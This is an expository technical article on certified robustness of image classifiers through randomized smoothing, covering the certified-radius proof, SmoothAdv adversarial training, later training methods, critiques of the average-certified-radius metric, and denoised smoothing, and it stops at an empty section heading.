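# Certified robustness through adversarially trained smoothed classifiers (SmoothAdv) and denoised smoothing

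## How randomized smoothing certifies a prediction, and where the certificate stops

Randomized smoothing builds image classifiers with a mathematical guarantee that no change to an image's pixels within a stated distance will alter the answer. It adds different random noise to each of many copies of the image, runs an ordinary classifier on them and returns the most common class. The guarantee is useful only if the ordinary classifier works well on noisy images. In *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) introduced SmoothAdv, a training method that improves the classifier itself. Denoised smoothing, from 2020, leaves the classifier unchanged and puts a noise-removing model in front of it.

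Given an image that a neural network classifies correctly, an attacker can usually find a change too small for a person to notice that makes the network misclassify it. The altered image is called an adversarial example. Some defenses are empirical, meaning that they have withstood the attacks people have tried. The most successful of these is adversarial training, which trains a network on inputs altered to make the current model fail. But a failed attack doesn't prove that others will fail, and stronger attacks later broke many published empirical defenses. A certified defense comes with a proof that no change within a specified set will make the network misclassify the input. Before randomized smoothing, such proofs required analyzing the network's internals, and nobody had made that work for networks large enough for ImageNet.

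Most work on smoothing reports results on two image benchmarks, ImageNet and CIFAR-10. ImageNet contains photographs in 1,000 classes, and researchers usually feed them to networks at 224 × 224 pixels. CIFAR-10 contains 32 × 32 colour images in ten classes. Random guessing has an accuracy of 0.1% on ImageNet and 10% on CIFAR-10.

### The radius and why it holds

The ordinary classifier is the base classifier, f. The smoothed classifier, g, returns the class that f gives most often when Gaussian noise is added to the input x:

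g(x) = the class c with the largest P(f(x + ε) = c), where ε ~ N(0, σ²I).

The noise level σ is the standard deviation of the noise on each pixel value, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. Let p_A be the probability that f gives the winning class on a noisy copy, and p_B the probability of the runner-up. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that g gives the same answer for every change to x smaller than

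R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. It turns a probability into a number of standard deviations above the mean, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.975) ≈ 1.96. The size of a change is its ℓ2 distance, the square root of the sum of squared pixel changes.

Salman and colleagues give a short proof using h(x), the probability that f returns a particular class on a noisy copy of x. The proof relies on the fact that Φ⁻¹(h(x)) changes by at most 1/σ per unit of ℓ2 distance, whatever f is. Among base classifiers with h(x) = p, h changes fastest in a given direction when the boundary is flat and perpendicular to that direction, with the class on one side and everything else on the other. For this boundary, h changes at a rate equal to the height of the bell curve at Φ⁻¹(p), divided by σ. The slope of Φ⁻¹ at p is one over that height, so the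 heights cancel and leave 1/σ.

An attacker who moves the image a distance r can lower Φ⁻¹(p_A) by at most r/σ and raise Φ⁻¹(p_B) by at most r/σ. The prediction can change only if the two values meet, which requires 2r/σ to be at least Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B). The smallest r that satisfies this is R.

The argument doesn't depend on the architecture of f, so the method works for networks of any size. R is also the largest radius that can be certified from p_A and p_B alone. For any perturbation longer than R, Cohen and colleagues construct a base classifier with the same p_A and p_B whose smoothed prediction changes. This is again the classifier with a flat decision boundary. Real networks don't have flat boundaries, so an image may well be safe far beyond its certified radius. The same paper constructs a case where the true radius is infinite but the certified radius is arbitrarily close to zero.

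In practice most papers use a simpler formula. The runner-up can have at most the probability that the winner leaves over, so p_B ≤ 1 − p_A, and substituting this gives

R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

Delattre, Caillon and colleagues (2025) point out in *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* that the two-probability version can certify an image even when p_A is below one half, which the simplified version never can. However, the two-probability version needs valid confidence bounds for several classes at once, and they found that some earlier papers had got this wrong.

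### Certifying one image

Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it by sampling. Their procedure first draws 100 noisy copies of the input and takes the class f predicts most often as its guess at the winner. It then draws n = 100,000 fresh copies and counts how many f puts in that class. From the count it computes a lower confidence bound on p_A, which has at most a 0.1% chance (α = 0.001) of exceeding the true value. If the bound exceeds one half, the procedure returns the class and the radius σΦ⁻¹(bound). Otherwise it abstains. The guarantee holds even if the first step guesses the wrong class, because that class will almost never produce a bound above one half, and so the procedure will almost always abstain.

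With σ = 0.5, a lower bound of 0.9 gives a radius of about 0.64, a bound of 0.99 gives 1.16, and a bound of 0.999 gives 1.55. The last step, less than one percentage point of extra agreement, adds almost 0.4 to the radius. A change of ℓ2 size 1.0 could alter one pixel value by the full 255 intensity levels, 100 values by about 25 levels each, or 1,000 values by about 8 levels each.

The certified radius grows so quickly as p_A approaches 1 that its average can mislead. *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) compares two classifiers on a balanced two-class problem with σ = 1 and 200 noise samples per image. One has p_A = 0.9 on every image, and the other always predicts the same class. The second has the larger average certified radius, 0.913 against 0.909, although it is wrong on half the images. Certified accuracy at radius r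 doesn't have this problem. It is the share of test images that the smoothed classifier gets right with a certified radius of at least r.

Sampling also limits the radius. If all n copies land in the same class, the lower bound on p_A is α^(1/n). For n = 100,000 this is about 0.99993, which gives a maximum radius of about 3.8σ. For n = 10,000 the maximum is about 3.2σ. Improving the base classifier cannot raise this maximum, and ten times the computation raises it by only 0.6σ. Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds on one graphics card to certify an ImageNet image with 100,000 samples, and 15 seconds for a CIFAR-10 image.

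### Gaussian training and the choice of σ

An off-the-shelf network makes a poor base classifier because noisy images are very different from those it was trained on. In *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing*, Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues (2021) smoothed a CIFAR-10 network trained without noise. Smoothing at σ = 0.25 reduced its accuracy from at least 78% on every class to zero on at least eight of the ten classes.

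The remedy in Cohen and colleagues is Gaussian training: add noise of level σ to the training images and otherwise train as usual. This became the standard baseline, and adversarial training and denoisers both aim to push p_A above what it achieves. The resulting certified accuracies on ImageNet, in percent, are:

| Noise level | Clean (radius 0) | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 | Radius 2.0 | Radius 2.5 | Radius 3.0 |
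|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.25 | 67 | 49 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| σ = 0.50 | 57 | 46 | 37 | 29 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| σ = 1.00 | 44 | 38 | 33 | 26 | 19 | 15 | 12 |

The main result is a certified accuracy of 49% at radius 0.5. These numbers come from 500 test images, so differences of two or three percentage points between methods may be noise.

The zeros are the sampling ceiling at work. At σ = 0.25 it sits at about 0.95, just short of the column for radius 1.0, and at σ = 0.5 it sits at about 1.9. (The summary table at the front of the paper attributes the 19% at radius 2.0 to σ = 0.5. That has to be a slip, since the ceiling rules it out and the full results give σ = 1.0.)

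As the columns show, more noise makes it possible to certify larger radii but lowers accuracy at smaller ones, and clean accuracy drops from 67% to 44%. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy falls from 83% at σ = 0.12 to 47% at σ = 1.0. With the best σ chosen separately for each radius, Gaussian training certifies 61% of CIFAR-10 images at radius 0.25, 43% at 0.5 and 22% at 1.0. A table that picks the best model at each radius can look better than any single model in it, but a deployed system has to use one σ.

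### Limits that hold for every base classifier

Each certificate has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong, so the expected number of false certificates over the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images is at most ten. The certificate also describes an ideal vote over infinitely many noisy copies of the input, while a deployed classifier uses a finite number of copies and abstains when the vote is too close. On ImageNet at σ = 0.25, Cohen and colleagues saw 12% abstentions with 100 copies and 1% with 10,000. They also note that an attacker can force frequent abstentions with perturbations just inside the certified radius that make the vote nearly tied.

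The guarantee covers only changes within the certified ℓ2 radius. Rotating an image or shifting it sideways can look like a small change to a person even though it is large in ℓ2 distance. Research on adversarial examples more commonly limits attackers with an ℓ∞ bound, which caps how much any single pixel value may change. An ℓ2 certificate also implies an ℓ∞ one. If each of d pixel values changes by at most e, the ℓ2 size of the change is at most e√d, so a certified ℓ2 radius r protects against changes of up to r/√d in each pixel value.

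Dividing by √d leaves a small per-pixel guarantee. CIFAR-10 images have d = 3,072 values, and Salman and colleagues convert an ℓ2 radius of 0.435 into 2/255, or two intensity levels per pixel. ImageNet images have about 150,000 values, so a radius of 1.5 is roughly one level, and the radius of 0.5 behind the 49% headline figure is a third of a level. A common test for empirical defenses allows eight levels. Certifying eight levels on ImageNet with this conversion would require an ℓ2 radius of about 12. Because sampling limits the radius to 3.8σ, σ would have to be above 3, which is far more noise than any model in the table tolerates.

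Three papers from early 2020 found that other kinds of noise do essentially no better than Gaussian noise at certifying ℓ∞ robustness. Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020), in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, showed that any noise distribution giving a fixed ℓ∞ radius for all base classifiers needs a variance that grows in proportion to d on 99% of the pixels. Since pixel values have a fixed range, the noise eventually overwhelms the image as d grows. They conclude that dividing the Gaussian ℓ2 radius by √d is almost optimal.

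In *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020) bounded the radius directly for noise drawn independently for each pixel. They considered an attacker who shifts every pixel by the same amount, against a classifier that uses only the sum of the pixels. A sum of many independent terms is close to Gaussian whatever their distribution, so non-Gaussian noise is subject to the same limits as Gaussian noise. The largest certifiable ℓ∞ radius falls as 1/√d, where d is the input dimension, and as 1/d for uniform noise.

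*Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (Yang, Duan and colleagues, 2020) gives the broadest result. It shows that the 1/√d limit on the ℓ∞ radius holds for any noise distribution, even one that differs from image to image, as long as smoothing does not make well-separated inputs indistinguishable. This assumes that the certificate uses only the base classifier's class probabilities under noise. Yang and colleagues point to an existing method that collects more information and gets larger radii, but it takes about 100 times as much computation.

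Claims about whether dimension also hurts plain ℓ2 certificates are mostly compatible, though they appear to conflict. Kumar and colleagues exempt the ℓ2 case, and Cohen and colleagues argue that high resolution helps, because a larger picture of the same scene stays recognizable under more noise per pixel. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024), however, cites an upper bound on the ℓ2 radius with a factor of 1/√d. The bound multiplies 5/√d by the radius of a ball that holds a given share of the noise, and for Gaussian noise with fixed σ that radius grows as σ√d. The √d factors cancel, leaving a bound of about 5σ, which is looser than the sampling ceiling.

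Smoothing can also shrink the region assigned to a particular class. If a class occupies a narrow wedge of the space of images, most noisy copies of a point near the tip land outside the wedge. The vote then goes to neighbouring classes, so the smoothed classifier's wedge is shorter than the original. Mohapatra and colleagues proved that every bounded class region, and every sufficiently narrow unbounded one, shrinks in this way once σ is large enough. For CIFAR-10, "sufficiently narrow" includes any region that fits inside a cone with a half-angle below about 83 degrees, where 90 degrees would be a flat boundary.

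The effect shows up in trained models. With Gaussian training at σ = 0.12, a CIFAR-10 classifier got 67% of cats and 92% of automobiles right. At σ = 1.0, it got 22% of cats and 68% of ships right. Overall certified accuracy doesn't show these differences between classes. Training on 10 or 25 noisy copies of each image instead of one narrowed the gap a little, but 50 copies widened it.

Using less noise near class boundaries and more where the classifier is confident would ease the shrinking, the loss of clean accuracy and the sudden drop to zero, but σ can vary very little in high dimensions. Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann (2021) established this limit in *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing* and showed that earlier attempts to vary σ lacked valid guarantees. For a CIFAR-10 image with p_A = 0.999, no certificate can cover a neighbouring point whose noise level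 is below 95.3% of the image's own. For ImageNet the figure is 99.4%, and a useful radius requires the two noise levels to be even closer. Their own scheme respects these limits, but it relieved only some of the problems in tests on CIFAR-10 and the handwritten digits of MNIST.

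## SmoothAdv: adversarial training aimed at the smoothed classifier

Since σ can hardly vary between images, the main way left to enlarge certificates is to raise p_A by training a base classifier that handles noise better. Gaussian training uses only random noise for this. SmoothAdv first moves each training image in a direction that hurts the smoothed classifier, then adds the noise and trains on the result. Salman and colleagues certify with the sampling procedure of Cohen and colleagues unchanged, so a weak attack during training can lower certified accuracy but can't invalidate a guarantee.

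### Attacking the vote

An attacker usually follows the gradient of a classifier's loss with respect to the pixels. This fails on the smoothed classifier, because a count of sampled votes doesn't respond to a tiny change in the image. SmoothAdv works with the probabilities behind the votes instead. Let F_y(x) be the probability that the network assigns to the correct class y. The attack draws m noise vectors δ₁, …, δ_m and looks for the image x′ within ℓ2 distance ε of x that maximizes

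−log[ (1/m) Σ F_y(x′ + δ_i) ].

Cohen and colleagues had suggested a very similar loss, which takes the logarithm of each probability before averaging:

(1/m) Σ −log F_y(x′ + δ_i).

Cohen et al. found that attacks did not work well when they maximized the average of the log losses over noisy copies of the input. SmoothAdv averages the probabilities first and then takes the log. Suppose there are ten noisy copies. In case A, the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 on nine copies and 0.0001 on the tenth. In case B, it gives 0.45 on all ten. Averaging the losses gives about 1.02 for A and 0.80 for B, so an attack using that objective prefers A, even though the average probability of the correct class is 0.81 in A and only 0.45 in B. Averaging the probabilities first gives losses of about 0.21 and 0.80, so SmoothAdv prefers B.

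| | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| −log of the average (SmoothAdv) | 0.21 | 0.80 |
| Average of the −logs | 1.02 | 0.80 |

An attacker maximizing the average of the −logs would choose case A, where nine of the ten copies still vote for the correct class. SmoothAdv selects case B, where if a single rival class held the remaining 0.55 probability, it would win all ten votes.

The gradients differ in the same way. Both are weighted sums of the gradients of −log F_y on each copy. Averaging the −logs gives every copy a weight of 1/m, while SmoothAdv weights each copy by its share of the total correct-class probability. In case A, the copy that the network already gets wrong has a weight of 0.1 under averaging and about 0.00001 under SmoothAdv, so the SmoothAdv attack concentrates on votes it can still change.

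With a single noise draw, however, the two losses are identical. Salman and colleagues trained all their ImageNet models with one draw, so the order of the logarithm and the average can't explain any of the improvement on ImageNet.

The strength of a SmoothAdv attack on a trained model depends heavily on the number of noise draws. Against the CIFAR-10 classifiers of Cohen and colleagues, SmoothAdv with one draw was weaker than an ordinary attack on the base classifier. It grew stronger as draws increased to 128, and further draws made no noticeable difference.

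Salman and colleagues also tried an attack that never computes the network's gradient. It uses Stein's lemma, by which the gradient of the average of F_y(x′ + δ) equals the average of (δ/σ²)·F_y(x′ + δ). If noise in some direction tends to come with a higher correct-class probability, moving the image in that direction raises the average. Unlike the estimate SmoothAdv uses, this one is unbiased, and it works even on hard votes. But the attack was weak, and they suspect the estimate is too noisy.

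In a rough calculation for a CIFAR-10 image with F_y near 1, each term has a length of about √3072/σ, or 55/σ. Averaging 128 terms reduces the random error to about 5/σ, but the true gradient is never longer than 0.4/σ.

### The training loop

For each training image x with label y, SmoothAdv does the following:

1. Draw m noise vectors from N(0, σ²I).
2. Starting from x, take T steps that increase the SmoothAdv loss on the m noisy copies, staying within distance ε of x.
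3. Add the same m noise vectors to the altered image and update the network's weights on the m results, all labelled y.

Reusing the noise is meant to stabilize the attack. The limit ε starts at zero and grows over the first ten passes through the training data. Salman and colleagues ran the loop with two standard attacks. Projected gradient descent (PGD) searches for the worst image within distance ε, while decoupled direction and norm (DDN) searches for the closest image that the classifier gets wrong.

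Each attack step needs a pass through the network for every noisy copy of an image. With T steps and m copies, one image takes (T + 1)m passes, or 88 for ten steps and eight copies, compared with one pass in Gaussian training. On ImageNet, SmoothAdv limited the computation by using one PGD step or two DDN steps. Training still took up to six days on four graphics cards, compared with about two days for Gaussian training. CIFAR-10 models took between a few hours and a few days on one card.

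### Certified accuracy

To isolate the effect of training, Salman and colleagues kept the networks of Cohen and colleagues: ResNet-50 for ImageNet and the deeper ResNet-110 for CIFAR-10. They certified 500 ImageNet images and all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. Their best certified accuracies, in percent, are:

| Dataset and training | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 | Radius 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
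| ImageNet, Gaussian | 49 | 37 | 29 | 19 |
| ImageNet, SmoothAdv | 56 | 45 | 38 | 28 |
| CIFAR-10, Gaussian | 43 | 22 | 13 | 7 |
| CIFAR-10, SmoothAdv | 58 | 38 | 29 | 18 |
| CIFAR-10, SmoothAdv with extra data | 63 | 37 | 29 | 18 |

Each entry comes from whichever model did best at that radius on the test images, which favours the method with more models to choose from. On ImageNet, SmoothAdv had 24 models and Gaussian training had three. On CIFAR-10, it was several hundred against four. With 500 images, each ImageNet figure also has a standard error of about two percentage points. (The paper's full ImageNet results are slightly lower than its summary, with a best of 43% at radius 1.0 and 37% at 1.5.)

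Selection doesn't account for the whole gain. At σ = 0.25 on ImageNet, PGD training with ε of 0.5, 1.0 and 2.0 gave certified accuracies of 54%, 54% and 52% at radius 0.5, compared with 49% for Gaussian training. With ε at 4.0, certified accuracy fell to 45%, and clean accuracy was 49%, compared with 67% for Gaussian training. On CIFAR-10 the standard error is about half a point, so sampling error can't explain gains of 15 points. But at least three CIFAR-10 runs failed outright, ending at about 10% accuracy at every certifiable radius, which is what a classifier that always returns the same class would get.

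The extra data consisted of ImageNet photographs shrunk to 32 × 32 pixels, used for pre-training, and 500,000 initially unlabelled images, which a standard network had labelled. Using both raised certified accuracy at radius 0.25 from 73% to 81%, but had almost no effect at radii of 1.0 and above.

Salman and colleagues tested whether ordinary adversarial training of the base classifier would do as well as SmoothAdv. They trained one version directly on adversarial examples and another on adversarial examples with Gaussian noise added. Both had lower certified accuracy than SmoothAdv. All three methods used two attack steps and one noise draw, so SmoothAdv's advantage in this test came from including the noise in the attack and then training on the same noisy image.

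When its ℓ2 guarantee is converted to ℓ∞, the best CIFAR-10 model certifies 68.2% of images against changes of up to two intensity levels per pixel, with 86.2% clean accuracy. The previous best certified accuracy was 63.8%. This model was selected from all those trained for the paper, including the ones that used extra data. On ImageNet, SmoothAdv certifies 38.2% of images against changes of up to one level, compared with 28.6% for Gaussian training.

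### One model against another

The table above compares the best of many models. In their 2025 paper, Sun and colleagues instead compared one model per method at each noise level. Their certified accuracies on ImageNet at σ = 0.5, in percent, are:

| Training | Clean (radius 0) | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 57.2 | 45.8 | 37.2 | 28.6 |
| SmoothAdv | 53.6 | 49.4 | 43.3 | 36.8 |

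SmoothAdv loses 3.6 points of clean accuracy and gains 8.2 points of certified accuracy at radius 1.5. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.25, it loses 8 points of clean accuracy and gains 15 points of certified accuracy at radius 0.75.

In the re-test, Sun and colleagues also strengthened the CIFAR-10 baseline by running Gaussian training with four noisy copies of each image. At radius 0.5, the baseline's best certified accuracy was 50%, up from 43% in the original comparison, while SmoothAdv reached 57%. SmoothAdv's lead fell from 15 points to 7 at that radius, and from 16 to 10 at radius 1.0. Part of the original gain therefore probably came from training on more noisy copies, which Gaussian training can do without any attack.

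### Four successors

Later methods kept the goal of a better base classifier but changed the training loss. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2020) dropped the attack in *MACER* and added a differentiable version of the certified radius to the loss. The added term penalizes correctly classified images whose radius is below a target. Misclassified images contribute only to the ordinary classification loss. They report 39% less training time on ImageNet than adversarial training.

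Jeong and Shin (2020), in *Consistency Regularization for Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers*, also trained without adversarial attacks. They penalize the network when its predictions differ between noisy copies of the same image, and two copies are enough. One of their CIFAR-10 models was more robust than those from competing methods and trained 2.7 times faster. The penalty also works when added to SmoothAdv.

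SmoothAdv limits the attack to the same distance ε for every image, even those whose certified radius already exceeds ε. Jeong, Park and colleagues (2021) removed this limit in *SmoothMix* and noticed that the smoothed classifier is often more confident about the distant adversarial image than about the original. That adversarial image then has a large certified radius of its own, which leaves less room for the original's. SmoothMix therefore trains on blends of the two images. The more of the adversarial image a blend contains, the closer its label is to equal probability for every class.

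CAT-RS, from *Confidence-aware Training of Smoothed Classifiers for Certified Robustness* (2022), uses the classifier's confidence under noise to separate easy images from hard ones, and applies a different loss to each group. Its improvement over earlier methods was largest at σ = 1.0.

Sun and colleagues re-tested all four on CIFAR-10. The table gives certified accuracies in percent at σ = 0.5. The last two rows are for versions of their own simple method.

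| Training | Clean (radius 0) | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 | Average certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 68.7 | 45.7 | 23.7 | 9.4 | 0.562 |
| MACER | 64.7 | 49.5 | 34.0 | 19.2 | 0.680 |
| SmoothAdv | 65.3 | 49.9 | 33.7 | 19.5 | 0.684 |
| Consistency | 64.1 | 50.3 | 35.9 | 22.6 | 0.716 |
| SmoothMix | 60.6 | 49.3 | 37.6 | 26.4 | 0.738 |
| CAT-RS | 62.3 | 50.5 | 38.5 | 27.1 | 0.757 |
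| Simple method, no attack | 68.5 | 51.0 | 32.4 | 16.7 | 0.672 |
| Simple method, full | 59.3 | 49.6 | 38.9 | 29.0 | 0.760 |

Accuracy at radius 0.5 barely changes from MACER to CAT-RS. The later methods improve accuracy mainly at large radii, and all of them have lower clean accuracy than Gaussian training.

### Average certified radius and hard images

Since MACER, researchers have mostly judged these methods by average certified radius, shown in the last column. This is the mean radius over the test set, with misclassified images counting as zero. Sun and colleagues surveyed 13 papers on smoothing from leading conferences between 2020 and 2024. Seven of them claimed the best results so far based on this average, without improving certified accuracy at every radius.

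They object that the average radius rewards progress on images that are already easy, because the radius climbs steeply as p_A nears 1. Raising p_A from 0.99 to 0.999 adds as much as raising the correct-class probability from 0 to 0.76 on an image that the base classifier always gets wrong, while raising that probability only to 0.49 would add nothing. The ranking of two classifiers can also depend on the number of noise samples. In the two-class example from the previous section, the better classifier is behind with 200 samples per image, ahead with 100, and behind again with 50.

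Sun and colleagues then looked for signs that training methods had come to favour easy images. On CIFAR-10, they measured how often each base classifier gives the correct class on noisy copies of each test image. With SmoothAdv and its successors, more images have rates near 0% and more have rates near 100% than with Gaussian training. They also compared the size of the weight updates caused by easy and hard images. The ratio of easy to hard is about 0.45 for Gaussian training, 1.00 for SmoothAdv and 4.28 for CAT-RS.

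Salman and colleagues report a similar shift in abstention rates. When certifying CIFAR-10 images at σ = 1.0, the Gaussian-trained classifier abstains on 29.5% of them, while the SmoothAdv model that does best at radius 2.0 abstains on 13.2%. They present the lower rate as an advantage, but the additional predictions are mostly wrong. The Gaussian-trained classifier is right on 47% of images and wrong on about 24%, while the SmoothAdv model is right on 44% and wrong on about 43%. The procedure certifies wrong predictions just as it does right ones.

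If favouring easy images raises the average, then a method that does so openly should match the others. The simple method starts with Gaussian training and makes three changes:

- Partway through, it permanently discards training images that the classifier usually gets wrong under noise.
- It shows the remaining images more often the larger their estimated certified radius.
- It uses an attack to replace harmless noise vectors with harmful ones of the same length.

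At σ = 1.0, the method discards 42% of the CIFAR-10 training set and still reaches an average certified radius of 0.844, compared with 0.815 for CAT-RS. On ImageNet, it achieves 85% to 96% of the best earlier method's improvement over Gaussian training.

The full method includes an attack, so the version without it is a better test of whether adversarial examples are necessary. At σ = 0.5, this version has higher certified accuracy than SmoothAdv up to radius 0.75, and its clean accuracy is almost the same as that of Gaussian training. SmoothAdv does better from radius 1.0, by 1.3 points there and by 2.8 at radius 1.5. At σ = 0.25, SmoothAdv leads by 2.4 points at radius 0.5 and by 9 at 0.75. On CIFAR-10, then, the attack helps mainly near the largest radius that each noise level can certify. These results also suggest that concentrating on easy images need not reduce clean accuracy by much,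 and that the attack causes much of the loss.

Sun and colleagues accept that the gains at large radii are real and that the field has progressed. They recommend reporting the best certified accuracy over all noise levels at each radius, and the full distribution of p_A. Salman and colleagues had already reported certified accuracy in this way, so the criticism of average certified radius does not undermine their main results.

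## Denoised smoothing: certifying a classifier without retraining it

Gaussian training, SmoothAdv and its successors all train a new base classifier. A customer of a commercial image-recognition service can't retrain the service's model, and a company may not want to maintain a second, robust version of a model it already runs. Smoothing the existing model directly barely works. In *Denoised Smoothing*, Salman, Sun and colleagues (2020) smoothed a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet without noise and could certify only 4% of images at radius 0.5. The smoothed model classified only 12% of unattacked images correctly.

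Their remedy is to clean up each noisy copy before the classifier sees it. A denoiser D takes the noisy image and estimates the original, and the pretrained classifier f labels the estimate. The smoothed classifier is then

g(x) = the class c with the largest P(f(D(x + ε)) = c), where ε ~ N(0, σ²I).

Only D needs training. The weights of f never change.

### Why the certificate still holds

The proof of the certified radius holds for any base classifier, including a denoiser followed by a classifier. The certification procedure also stays the same, with each noisy copy passing through both models. Like a weak attack in SmoothAdv, a poor denoiser can lower certified accuracy but can't invalidate a certificate. The guarantee applies only to the combined, smoothed system, so an image sent straight to f has no certified protection.

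Before denoised smoothing, denoisers had a poor record as defenses. Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017), in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, trained one to remove adversarial perturbations, and it won a defense competition at the NIPS machine-learning conference. But they tested it on attacks computed without the denoiser in place. Athalye and Carlini (2018), in *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, ran an ordinary PGD attack on the denoiser and classifier together, and changes of at most four intensity levels per pixel cut accuracy on ImageNet to 0%.

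In denoised smoothing, the denoiser has the easier task of removing Gaussian noise that the defender added at a known level, and the certificate accounts for the attacker's perturbation. A NeurIPS reviewer of *Denoised Smoothing* (2020) asked for evidence that the method is secure when the attacker has access to the denoiser. The certificate already covers this case, because it holds regardless of what the attacker knows.

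The closest predecessor to denoised smoothing is *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy* (Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues, 2018), which used an earlier and looser form of certified smoothing. To avoid training a full ImageNet model, Lecuyer and colleagues put a small autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce its input, in front of a pretrained classifier. They added noise after the autoencoder's first layer, then fine-tuned the classifier for 20,000 steps. Salman and colleagues skip the fine-tuning and also use the classifier's predictions to train the denoiser.

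### Two losses for the denoiser

The usual way to train a denoiser is to minimize the mean squared error (MSE) between its output and the clean image:

L_MSE = average of ‖D(x + ε) − x‖².

This ignores the classifier. The stability loss instead rewards the denoiser when the classifier gives the denoised image the same label as the clean one. Let F_c be the probability that the classifier assigns to class c. Then

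L_stab = average of −log F_c(D(x + ε)), where c = f(x).

If f labels a clean photograph "elephant" and gives "elephant" a probability of 0.5 after noising and denoising, the loss is 0.69, and at a probability of 0.9 it is 0.11. The target is the classifier's own answer on the clean image, right or wrong, so the training images need no labels. Using the true labels instead gave similar results.

Salman and colleagues also combined the two losses, training first with MSE and then fine-tuning with the stability loss. On ImageNet they used only MSE and this combination, because training with the stability loss from scratch took too much compute.

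The stability loss requires gradients backpropagated through the classifier to the denoiser. In the white-box case, the defender has the classifier's weights and can compute these gradients. In the black-box case, the defender can only submit images and see the classifier's predictions. The defender therefore trains the denoiser against surrogates, other classifiers whose weights are available, and relies on the denoiser also working with the target classifier.

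On CIFAR-10, a denoiser trained from scratch with the stability loss needed many surrogates to transfer well, especially at high noise levels, and Salman and colleagues used 14. When the denoiser was first trained with MSE, one surrogate was enough. On ImageNet they used a single surrogate, and a ResNet-18 and a ResNet-34 gave similar results for a ResNet-50 target. These are easy conditions for transfer, since all three networks belong to the same family and were trained on the same images.

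Denoisers trained with the stability loss certify more images than MSE denoisers in most of the tests, but their output looks worse. At σ = 1.0, a denoised image of an elephant has strange artifacts that the MSE version lacks. The stability loss has no term for pixel error, so it doesn't penalize artifacts that don't change the classifier's prediction. MSE weights every pixel equally, whether or not an error there changes the label. Liao and colleagues had seen a similar mismatch between pixel error and accuracy with adversarial noise. One of their two pixel-trained denoisers had less than half the pixel error of the other, but its accuracy under a weak attack was 20%, compared with 51%.

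### Certified accuracy

The table gives the best certified accuracies, in percent, for ResNet-50 on ImageNet and ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10. The Gaussian figures come from the same paper and differ by up to three percentage points from those of Cohen and colleagues.

| Dataset and method | Radius 0.25 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 0.75 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, no denoiser | 32 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
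| ImageNet, black-box denoiser | 48 | 31 | 19 | 12 | 4 |
| ImageNet, white-box denoiser | 50 | 33 | 20 | 14 | 6 |
| ImageNet, Gaussian training | 62 | 52 | 45 | 39 | 29 |
| CIFAR-10, no denoiser | 7 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10, black-box denoiser | 45 | 20 | 15 | 13 | 10 |
| CIFAR-10, white-box denoiser | 56 | 41 | 28 | 19 | 13 |
| CIFAR-10, Gaussian training | 59 | 45 | 31 | 21 | 13 |

On CIFAR-10, the white-box denoiser comes close to Gaussian training. Some of that closeness may be due to luck or selection, because the CIFAR-10 example in Salman and colleagues' released code runs certification on only 500 test images, and they report the best result over three denoiser architectures and several training schedules. The black-box denoiser is much weaker. At radius 1.5 it certifies 10% of images, no better than always guessing the same class.

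On ImageNet, not having access to the classifier lowers certified accuracy by only about two points, but denoised smoothing is far behind Gaussian training with or without that access. The gap widens with better classifiers, as another NeurIPS reviewer pointed out. At radius 0.5, Gaussian training certifies 36%, 44% and 52% with ResNet-18, ResNet-34 and ResNet-50, while the white-box denoiser certifies 29%, 32% and 33%. A stronger classifier hardly helps the denoised version, which suggests the denoiser was the bottleneck. Diffusion models, which are much stronger denoisers, later closed the gap.

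The ImageNet model with 33% certified accuracy at radius 0.5 also has lower clean accuracy than its Gaussian-trained counterpart (60% compared with 70%). *Denoised Smoothing with Sample Rejection for Robustifying Pretrained Classifiers* (Sheikholeslami, Lin and colleagues) attributes the lower accuracy to the classifier often being uncertain about denoised images, and adds a component that can reject samples.

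Salman and colleagues certified with 10,000 noisy copies per image, while Cohen and colleagues used 100,000. The smaller sample lowers the maximum radius that can be certified but has little effect at radius 0.5. With σ = 0.25, about 98.2% of 10,000 copies must agree to certify that radius, compared with 97.9% of 100,000. So the smaller sample can't explain a 19-point gap.

The method doesn't save much training time on ImageNet either. MSE training took about 9 hours on four graphics cards, and fine-tuning with the stability loss added 36 to 42 hours, for a total of about two days. Gaussian training of the whole classifier takes roughly as long. On CIFAR-10, training the smallest denoiser on one card took 47 minutes with MSE and almost 10 hours from scratch with the stability loss. Each noise level also needs its own denoiser, whereas *Provable Defense by Denoised Smoothing with Learned Score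 Function* (Lee, 2021) uses one denoiser for all levels. The practical advantages are that the classifier stays unchanged and one denoiser can serve several classifiers.

### An independent re-run

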